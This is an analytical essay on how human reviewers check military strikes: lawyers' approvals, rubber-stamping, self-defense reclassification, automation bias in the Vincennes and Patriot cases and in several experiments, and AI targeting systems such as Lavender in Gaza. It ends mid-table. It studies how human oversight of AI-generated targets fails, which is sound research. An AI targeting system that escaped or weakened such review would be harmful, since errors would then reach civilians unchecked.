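This may help explain why Liddick told his commander only that he had no legal objection to striking the three people on the screen, although he was uneasy and his instinct was to wait. The Army's professional rules also allowed him to raise moral concerns. But he had worked hard to win over a unit in which some people saw lawyers as obstructive, and he writes that "no one wanted to hear 'no.'" His commander could not have known from his answer that he had doubts.

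### Do lawyers restrain force or license it?

In his dissertation, Jones concludes that military lawyers use the laws of war to minimize violence but also to "enable, legitimise and sometimes even extend it." After the Vietnam War, many American commanders believed that legal limits had helped to lose it. Military lawyers replied that many of those limits had been political, not legal, and began teaching commanders what the law allowed as well as what it forbade. Some lawyers told commanders that they could do things the commanders had assumed were illegal. Officers came to value law as a "force multiplier," partly because it helped them answer accusations of war crimes.

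A lawyer who corrects a commander's mistake about the law has not let a bad proposal through. Jones's argument is more relevant to review for the effect a lawyer's approval has on everyone else. Levin and Jones discuss how a soldier of 18 or 25 can set aside his doubts because a strike has already been through a legal and technical procedure. Commanders may also be less careful, since most of those Jones asked thought the lawyer was responsible for the operation.

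Adding a lawyer could therefore make review worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a commander working alone would catch 40% of wrong proposals. A lawyer joins and catches 30%, but the commander relies on the lawyer and catches only 10% of the rest. Together they catch 37%. A commander who stayed alert would do much better with a lawyer than without one.

Military lawyers reasonably object to being judged by how rarely they refuse. They say their advice comes early enough to change a bad plan before anyone has to reject it. General John Hyten, then the commander of US nuclear forces, gave an example in 2017. He said that if the president ordered something illegal, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options (quoted in Just Security's *Can We Do This?*). Jones found lawyers at lower levels doing much the same by suggesting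 a different weapon, a safer time or a wait for more intelligence. One told him that legal advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision."

Both accounts can be true of the same lawyer. Discussing how to make a strike lawful may lead the staff to choose a smaller bomb, or only to write a better justification.

### How often do reviewers refuse?

No armed force appears to publish a count of the strikes its reviewers refused, so the evidence is mostly anecdotes. One of the more specific comes from John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel for much of the 2000s. He told Newsweek in 2011 that the agency's lawyers wrote a short dossier on each person it wanted permission to kill, and that senior lawyers sent some back because the evidence was thin, such as when it showed only that the man was thought to have been at a meeting.

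Rizzo said he saw about one request a month, so he had far more time for each than the approvers in Baghdad. But a dossier he sent back could still be approved later, perhaps with better evidence, or perhaps with the same evidence in more persuasive language. His account would be stronger if he had said how many requests went back and what had changed in the ones that were later approved.

The Uruzgan file contains a clearer example. Before that night, Special Forces teams under fire from a compound had sometimes asked the commander at Kandahar for an air strike. According to Geographical Imaginations, he had agreed to some requests and refused others. It is impressive that he refused any, since the soldiers asking were in danger. Dutch and Danish officers also turned down missions against the Islamic State, but the public accounts don't contain enough information to calculate their refusal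 rate either.

The 1991 air war against Iraq was the first in which American lawyers systematically advised on targets. From headquarters in Florida and bunkers in Riyadh, they closely vetted planned targets. Their vetting did not prevent the bombing of the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad that February, which killed at least 408 civilians. American officers had thought the shelter was a military command post. Jones later asked people involved in the campaign whether they could have watched it for another 24 hours, or sent someone to see who went in and out.

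In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, allied governments could object to targets. President Jacques Chirac said afterward that Belgrade still had its bridges because France had opposed bombing them. If he was right, an ally could stop a strike, and the refusal had a lasting result. But France was making a political judgment about what was worth destroying, so its refusal is little evidence of whether anyone would have caught a factual error, and none of the allies stopped the bombing of the Chinese embassy.

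In most of these accounts, the strike could not go ahead without the consent of the person who refused. Much less is known about how often a commander drops a strike because an adviser objects. Those cases may be common even if few are recorded, since a commander who takes the advice usually has no reason to document a dispute.

### How to recognize a rubber stamp

If lawyers do remove bad proposals early, the final reviewers will have few to refuse. A headquarters where nobody checks anything would also have few refusals. Suppose staff in each of two headquarters draft 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and the final reviewers in each refuse two of the wrong ones.

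| | Lawyers advise early | Nobody checks early |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals dropped during drafting | 80 | 0 |
| Proposals that reach final review | 920 | 1,000 |
| Approval rate at final review | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 18 | 98 |
| Wrong share of those approved | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Approval rates alone would not distinguish the two headquarters. Comparing early drafts with final versions would show that the first had dropped 80 proposals. Changes to the target, weapon or hour in the surviving plans would also count as evidence of a meaningful check, while correcting a label or a missing form would not. Even a substantial change can leave the main danger in place, as moving the Hawija strike to midnight did.

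Another test is to give the same proposals to different reviewers. If one lawyer refuses ten out of 100 and another refuses one, they disagree about at least nine. Provided that each proposal has a right answer, one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Lindsay compared two legal advisers in Anbar who had opposite attitudes to approving missions. They might have produced a result like this, but their attitudes don't show which man was right more often. Agreement is also weak evidence of quality, since two lawyers who approve everything will never disagree.

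The most direct test is to plant errors. The organizers of an exercise could include a file on a building whose database entry is ten years old, or on a convoy whose description leaves out a child. They know which files are wrong, so they can calculate the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer misses all 20 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably below 14%. If the reviewer catches 16, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. A headquarters would need many more than 20 planted errors to compare two fairly good reviewers.

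People who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully, and they don't have a roomful of angry colleagues waiting for an answer, as Liddick did. A test with planted errors would therefore be better at measuring whether reviewers can find an error than whether they will object to it in a real operation. It would also be of little use for disputed questions of law, because the organizers would have to decide in advance which lawyer was right.

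### "Crystal clear" advice

Jones describes a legal adviser in Afghanistan who made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead. Nobody had positively identified the target, and children were present. The commander "wanted to strike the convoy" and disregarded him, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. Jones does not name the incident, but the details closely match the Uruzgan strike.

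If the case was Uruzgan, the lawyer's role was more complicated, according to McHale's file. Captain Brad Cowan, the legal adviser at Kandahar, arrived in the operations room shortly after 8 a.m. He was new to Afghanistan and had limited experience of targeting, but he immediately asked for the straight-line distance between the vehicles and the American team. A soldier measured it as 12.8 kilometers.

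Cowan told the headquarters' commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, that there were not enough grounds for a strike. He had seen nothing hostile in the video. The picture was so poor that he thought anyone the analysts could recognize as a child must be quite young. He also gave little weight to a few rifles in a country where most men had one. He suggested a show of force instead. Petit had just spoken to the colonel at Bagram and understood that the colonel wanted the vehicles destroyed. He still chose the helicopter search, which fitted his lawyer's advice.

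Cowan's advice therefore persuaded the commander who heard it, but it never reached the ground commander, who had his own authority to attack. To reach him, staff at Kandahar would have had to type a message to the drone crew, who would have radioed the air controller, who would have asked the ground commander to turn on his satellite phone. If Jones's adviser was Cowan, the commander who "wanted to strike" may have been the colonel at Bagram, but the colonel didn't order the attack.

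If Cowan was Jones's source, his advice may also have been less clear than he remembered. He told the investigators that the vehicles met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times," which was the ground commander's reason for attacking. He also said "imminent" meant "immediate" to him, although he did not think the threat was immediate. If he had said all this over the radio, the ground commander might have taken it as support for the strike.

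### Removing the person who objects

In 1991 a prominent Air Force planner had a legal adviser removed from the group that was choosing targets in Iraq. Jones attributes this to a "clash of personalities," so it is weak evidence that the planner was punishing an objection, but it shows how much a lawyer's place could depend on getting along with the people under review. Lawyers told Jones that they had to fit in to hear about decisions. When they gave unwelcome advice, commanders often told them to "stay in their lane."

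On a much larger scale, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks." He replaced them with less experienced generals from the National Guard, according to Just Security. Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice these officers give.

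On September 2, US forces began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs from Latin America. Three days later, an anonymous senior Pentagon official told The Intercept (2025) that the first strike was a criminal attack on civilians. He said that after the firings, the remaining lawyers "saw the writing on the wall" and became a rubber stamp. This is good evidence that at least one senior official believed it, but he did not describe any lawyer who had approved the strike against the lawyer's own judgment.

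The senior lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees US operations in the Caribbean, reportedly objected in August, before the first strike. Just Security cites a Washington Post report that government lawyers who raised concerns later lost their posts. Just Security also asks whether officials told military lawyers to answer only narrow questions and to take certain facts as given. If they did, a lawyer could be free to object but never get to consider what was wrong with the plan.

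The Pentagon rejected these accounts. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told The Independent that no Pentagon lawyers "with knowledge of these operations" had raised concerns about their legality "to any attorneys in the chain of command." The Center Square reported that another spokesperson said military and civilian lawyers "up and down the chain of command" had approved the strikes. Charles Young, the department's former acting general counsel, told a congressional committee that lawyers from several agencies had worked out the justification together, and uniformed lawyers who advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had taken part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* could not establish whether the top lawyers of the individual services had any role.

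Parnell's denial covered only strikes "conducted thus far" and concerns that lawyers had raised with other lawyers. The denial and the report could both be true if a lawyer had warned a commander in August about strikes that had not yet happened. Most of the reports of dissent depend on unnamed officials, which weakens them.

Even if every remaining lawyer approved the strikes, their agreement would be weak evidence that the strikes are legal. If officials remove or exclude lawyers who object, the rest will agree whether or not the plan is lawful. According to The Daily Beast, the administration calls the strikes collective self-defense, while legal scholars and lawmakers from both parties say they are illegal. Two former government lawyers argue in Just Security that the usual channels must have failed, because a group of lawyers convened by the White House used to review such plans. Their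 argument is persuasive only to people who already think the strikes are illegal.

Senior commanders can resign, but resigning does not necessarily stop an operation. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, announced in October that he would leave after about a year in a job that usually lasts three, reportedly because nobody had heeded his objections to the strikes. Legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reportedly advised commanders who believed they had received an unlawful order to ask to retire. An officer who does so can leave with a clear conscience, but the order passes to someone who may be more willing to carry it out. By early December the Pentagon had counted 21 strikes and 82 people killed.

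The dispute over the boats is about whether a whole campaign is legal, whereas most reviewers look for mistakes about a particular building or vehicle. But a lawyer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs for objecting to a campaign may well become more cautious about objecting to a single target.

### Moving a strike to an easier category

Commanders can also avoid a refusal by describing a strike as a kind that needs less review, most importantly self-defense. Armed forces have good reason to let soldiers under attack call for help without waiting for a lawyer or a distant headquarters, but the person who wants the strike often decides whether it counts as self-defense.

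In Uruzgan, the reason given for the strike affected who had to approve it. The air controller told McHale that the ground commander still believed a senior Taliban figure was in the vehicles, though the commander said he had ruled this out. To attack the convoy for that reason, the commander would have needed clearance from the air operations center in Qatar, where lawyers advised on targets. He could attack an imminent threat on his own authority. He also chose to hit the vehicles in open country. This was reasonable because it would put fewer bystanders at risk, but it also meant he didn't need the permission that Kandahar required for a strike on a residential compound.

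The informal "AirTIC" label caused the opposite problem from a false claim of self-defense. The headquarters at Kandahar took the label as a precaution, so staff did not start the emergency procedure, which would normally have included calling the lawyer. Cowan became involved only because the day captain was unsure about the rules and went to get him.

Colonel Georg Klein, a German commander, used the official term more deliberately near Kunduz on September 4, 2009. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank in a river. An American bomber found them but had to leave because it was low on fuel. To get more aircraft, Klein declared that he had troops in contact with the enemy, though the tankers were 8 to 10 kilometers from his position and he had no forces near them. The scholar Christiane Wilke, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, calls the declaration an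 "enabling fiction."

Two American jets arrived, and their crews suggested flying low over the crowd as a warning. Klein refused and had them bomb the tankers. Many of the people there were villagers collecting fuel. Germany later paid the families of 91 people killed and 11 injured. German prosecutors closed their criminal case against Klein in 2010, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that their investigation had been adequate. The court did not decide whether the strike itself was right.

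Klein made a false declaration on one night, but a unit can also routinely use the category with lighter review. The New York Times reported in 2021 on Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that chose targets in Syria from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people. People who had worked with the cell said it got around slower procedures by claiming self-defense. The rules allowed this when someone showed "hostile intent," which the larger task force interpreted broadly. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defense for about 80% of its strikes.

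According to the Times, pilots sometimes refused to drop bombs on questionable targets in crowded areas, and some members of the cell declined to take part in strikes on people who didn't seem to be fighting. CIA officers complained to special operations leaders. These objections may have saved some lives, but the cell kept operating in much the same way. The sources were mostly anonymous, but they came from different parts of the war effort, so they were less likely to be repeating one person's grievance.

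A simple calculation shows how much damage this can do to review. Suppose full review catches 80% of wrong proposals and the self-defense route catches 20%. Where *q* is the share of wrong proposals that go by the lighter route:

overall catch rate = 80% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*

If *q* is 80%, the overall catch rate is 32%. An auditor who examined only the full reviews would still find that they caught 80%, and might conclude the system was working well. The overall catch rate would be even lower if people sent their weakest cases by the easier route, because *q* would then be higher than 80%.

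The administration also reclassified the targets of the boat strikes. Police normally have to arrest suspected drug smugglers, but declaring them enemies in an armed conflict let the military kill them under the looser rules of war. Pentagon briefers told officials that they did not need to positively identify everyone aboard a boat, only to show a connection to a cartel or an affiliate, according to The Intercept (2025). Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the first strike, had his legal adviser with him in the operations center, along with specialists in intelligence and munitions. But an adviser who accepts those rules has much less to object to, since a weak link to a cartel may be enough.

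A reviewer can sometimes test a category more easily than the intelligence behind a strike. In Uruzgan, one soldier used a digital map to measure the distance to the vehicles, and someone could have measured the distance from Klein's position to the tankers just as quickly. That distance would have given the person approving the strike a good reason to ask which troops were in contact, though distance alone doesn't disprove a threat.

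## Do people defer more to a machine than to a colleague?

The reviewers described so far relied mostly on other people, such as the drone crew who relayed reports to Khod. Reviewers can also trust software too readily when it proposes a target. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it takes two forms. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a clinic that a system has labeled a barracks. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Someone who checks coordinates against a computerized no-strike list and gets no warning may conclude that the site is safe to bomb, even if the list is incomplete. Some US staff reportedly expected Maven to flag errors before the strike in Minab.

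The opposite error, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. Ignoring a correct warning about a hospital can be as deadly as accepting a wrong label, so teaching reviewers to distrust software could replace one kind of mistake with another.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and combines the results with other data. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

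The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings. The recordings showed the plane climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending toward them.

The F-14 label came from a signal that an operator matched to the wrong plane. He selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept picking up signals from the area around the airport as the airliner flew away. He received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of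 time zone and the plane was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

A petty officer then reported several times that the plane was losing altitude, though the screen at his own station would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. The ship's senior air-defense officer passed the reports to the captain without checking his own console. He had found the men reliable in the past and said he "had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching large displays that could not show altitude in real time, and he had less than four minutes between learning of the threat and deciding to fire.

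The officers on the Vincennes therefore deferred to colleagues while a machine had the correct data. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as algorithm aversion and states that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. This overstates what Aegis could do. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in 1988 that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The senior air-defense officer also never looked at the system's altitude reading, so he didn't consider and reject it.

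A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the captain's decision, but General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report that the plane was descending "may have been pivotal." The admiral who ran the investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

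During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot missile-defense batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents in March and April, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The software had classified one plane as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Operators saw the computers' conclusions displayed as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software.

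That trust would have suited the heavy missile attack that the designers had planned for. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. They fired at all nine missiles and at two coalition planes. Those two mistakes were about 0.005% of the flights but 18% of the 11 engagements. When real threats are this rare, a large share of a system's alarms can be false even if it almost never misidentifies a plane.

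Besides trust in the machine, the Defense Science Board blamed the Patriot errors on the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft, which had performed very poorly, and on weak data links with other air-defense systems. An operator who doubted an icon may therefore have had little else to consult. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

The two cases call for different remedies. The officers on the Vincennes needed to look at the machine's data, and Crowe suggested that the large displays show whether a plane was climbing or descending. The Patriot crews needed the knowledge and authority to question the machine's conclusions. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and an Army Research Laboratory team also wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise crews needed, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by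 widgets alone*. A general warning against trusting computers might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have prevented the downing of Flight 655.

### Experiments with human and machine advisers

Unlike an investigation, an experiment can show whether the same people would believe a human adviser as readily as a machine, because researchers can keep the advice identical and change only its stated source. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

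After five practice rounds, each person judged ten planes, with parts of each plane hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst," described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

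People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The human adviser persuaded people more often than the AI when both were well tested, but the AI was more persuasive when both were still in testing. These results don't support a general preference for machines. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that participants may have assumed a partly tested program is still better than a partly trained person.

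Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison group changed theirs in 12.1% and 11.1% of rounds, and that difference could also be due to chance. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as these for both groups, so the comparison between AI and human advice is more useful than the rates themselves.

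In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, members of the public followed its advice an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. They cover only AI advice, so they don't show whether people would have followed a mistaken colleague as often.

Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. They classify about 45% of the public's rounds and 44% of the cadets' as algorithm aversion. These figures are probably too high. According to the paper, they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of rounds counted (1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets) is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with any AI advice. If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed, participants who started with the right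 answer and kept it would be counted as rejecting correct advice. The 18.2% and 8.3% figures would then understate how often people gave up a right answer, because some participants given wrong advice were already wrong.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advice from assistants whom people had come to know. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced an invented wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (48.8%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (47.6%) changed their answer.

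The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks because the study had so few cadets that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but cadets advised by a robot changed their answers about as often as the others. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to measure its influence on them.

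*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, then showed them eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One picture reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it showed an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

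In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online when a robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than guessing at random. The results show that unsure people often give way to a confident-sounding robot. Because the experiments included no human adviser, they don't show whether people would have resisted a person who said the same things.

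| Study | Participants | Human adviser for comparison? | How often people changed their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Yes | More for the human if well tested, more for the AI if not |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes | 6.5% for AI, 6.1% for human |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 members of the public | Yes | 12.1% for AI, 11.1% for human |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Yes | 48.8% for robot, 47.6% for human |
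| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 adults | No | 58.3% and 67.3% when the robot disagreed |

The three studies that make the comparison suggest that people give a machine's advice about as much weight as a person's. None tested a current AI model, since the researchers scripted the advice or generated it at random. A language model's arguments and replies to objections might be more persuasive than a one-line recommendation.

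The participants were also cadets rather than serving officers, about 22 years old and taking part for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, so results from ordinary volunteers may exaggerate the problem among trained staff. Training is a plausible reason, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were better at recognizing the planes, getting 77% right during practice compared with the public's 52%.

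Working conditions could instead increase deference. A cadet looking at pictures of planes has no commander waiting for an answer and no orders about how far to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues note that an armed force can cause too much deference by instructing staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Patriot crews' training came close to doing this, and a test of individual psychology would not detect deference caused this way.

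### What changes how much people defer

Deference to AI seems to depend on experience with it, but doesn't fall steadily as experience grows. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI into one score. Those with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers more deferential. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, so these rates measure reliance on AI but don't show how often that reliance was wrong.

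Skill at the task also helps people resist advice from an AI. Participants who got every practice plane right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Advice from the well-tested human analyst changed answers about 24% of the time regardless of participants' skill, so the most skilled participants deferred more to that analyst than to the AI.

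The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't, whether the adviser was human or AI. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A military buyer could also be given an unreliable guide to a system's accuracy if the supplier tested it on easier images than those from the war.

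Explanations don't always reduce misplaced trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase it, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people verify the output themselves worked better. A reviewer of a proposed strike would probably find a link to a dated photograph of the building more useful than a paragraph on why the software chose it.

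Another common suggestion is to have people decide before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues propose a period of deliberation first, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. But participants in all four studies had already answered before they saw any advice, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first does little to protect people who are mostly guessing. None of the four studies compared people who decided first with people who saw the advice first, as reviewers of target lists usually do, including Lavender's reviewers in Gaza.

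The effect of time pressure is also unclear. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the plane and also allowed less time. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked once the picture reappeared, and they still deferred most of the time. They had seen each marked picture for less than a second, and extra thinking time couldn't give them the information they lacked.

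None of the four studies tested whether people miss what a machine fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, in which people could change an answer only after receiving advice. This may be the more serious gap for target reviewers, because they have nothing to disagree with when a system gives no warning.

### When is it a mistake to defer?

Deferring to a machine is a mistake only if the machine is less likely to be right. Suppose a person and a machine each label a building military or civilian, and their errors are independent. If *p* is the person's accuracy and *m* is the machine's:

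chance that the machine is right when they disagree = *m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)]

Press reports in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects at about 60% and human analysts' at 84%. At those rates, the machine would have been right in 22% of disagreements, so an analyst who deferred to it would usually have been wrong. The press figures are too old to describe the system that US forces used in Iran in 2026, and a newer public comparison is hard to find. The table keeps the analyst's accuracy at 84% and varies the machine's.

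| Machine's accuracy | Machine right when they disagree | Errors if the analyst always defers | Errors if the analyst never defers | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 84% | 50% | 16% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 78% | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |

If the machine is right 95% of the time, an analyst who always defers to it makes fewer than a third as many errors as one who never does. Insisting on human judgment would then lead to more deaths. But the last column shows that the analyst is still useful. The analyst and the machine would disagree in about 19% of cases, and if someone could investigate and correctly settle every disagreement, errors would fall from 5% to 0.8%. This benefit is lost if the analyst just accepts the machine's label, and it shrinks if both rely on the same outdated record.

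The formula makes Holbrook's participants look less foolish. The robot was right half the time and participants in the laboratory were right 72% of the time, so the robot was right in only about 28% of their disagreements. But participants didn't know this, and if they had assumed that a robot built to process images was right 80% of the time, they should have expected it to be right in 61% of disagreements. Changing their answers would then have been reasonable. Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have concluded that the robot was faulty because it disagreed half the time. This clue was weaker than it seems, because someone who feels they are nearly guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree about that often.

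Reviewers therefore need to know how accurate a system is, and an overall average may not be enough. Maven's early models did poorly in unfamiliar terrain, so an analyst who rightly deferred to a system in one region could be wrong to do so in another. People also made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has good reason to trust the next one, but is also less likely to notice if it is wrong.

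## How were AI-generated targets checked in Gaza?

After Hamas attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages, the Israeli military began bombing Gaza faster than its analysts could find targets by hand. The air force used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days, according to the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Analysts relied heavily on software to find more, and some have since told reporters how they checked its proposals.

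One system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other sites. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that its algorithms searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social media, and produced coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. If a proposal passed an analyst's vetting, a senior officer added it to the target list. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day. Witnesses have said much less about how analysts checked these buildings than about how they checked people.

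### From a score to a list

The second system, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, a report that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. Engineers supplied data on known militants, and the software learned which features those militants shared and looked for them in everyone else. People who spoke to the Washington Post said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers and addresses could raise a person's score.

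Somebody has to pick a cut-off to turn the scores into a list. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people score 90 or more, and 95% of them are militants. Another 10,000 score in the 80s, and 80% of them are militants. A further 20,000 score in the 70s, and half of them are militants.

| Cut-off | Names on the list | Militants | Wrongly listed | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
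| 80 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 27,500 | 12,500 | 31% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 makes the list four times as long but multiplies the errors by 25, because each new batch of people looks less like the known militants. At a cut-off of 70, 31% of the whole list is wrong, but half of the names added last are wrong. A test of the list at 90 would not have detected this because it would not have included those names.

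One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., said his unit lowered the cut-off on days when it ran short of targets, because superiors kept shouting for more. At times the definition of a Hamas operative was so broad that the software listed police officers and civil defense workers. Another source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software had learned to treat some civilians' ordinary phone habits as a sign of militancy, and raising the cut-off would not have fully corrected that.

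### What six officers described

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Four of them said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. According to his sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the software had picked a person.

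The sources said that for suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was male, since the armed groups have no women members. B. checked this by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human." A strike still needed a separate estimate of civilian harm.

The voice check could catch some errors, such as when a militant's wife was now using his phone. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. If he was right, the check would have missed most of the errors.

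Applying the 10% error rate to all 37,000 names gives 3,700 errors, but nobody has said how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, so this isn't an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The rate may also not apply to the whole list. The list was at its longest at 37,000 names, presumably with a low cut-off, and the sample may have come from a shorter, more accurate version. That matters more than the size of the sample. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7% and 14%. Staff also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which runs Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so they might have counted a police officer as a correct result.

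The six officers differed on the timing. One, E., said the army stopped bombing junior militants on a mass scale after about two weeks at most. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks after that. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently, but their accounts leave it unclear how long the 20-second checks went on.

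### Was there time for a longer check?

Another of Abraham's sources defended the short checks by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target." The Washington Post's reporting allows a rough test of this claim. Its sources said about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the military's target center early in the war. They said many of the analysts had to vet proposals from the Gospel and Lavender, and that vetting each one took between three minutes and five hours. The table assumes that 100 of the analysts vetted only Lavender's names, in 12-hour shifts.

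| Time for each name | Reviewer hours for 37,000 names | Days for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
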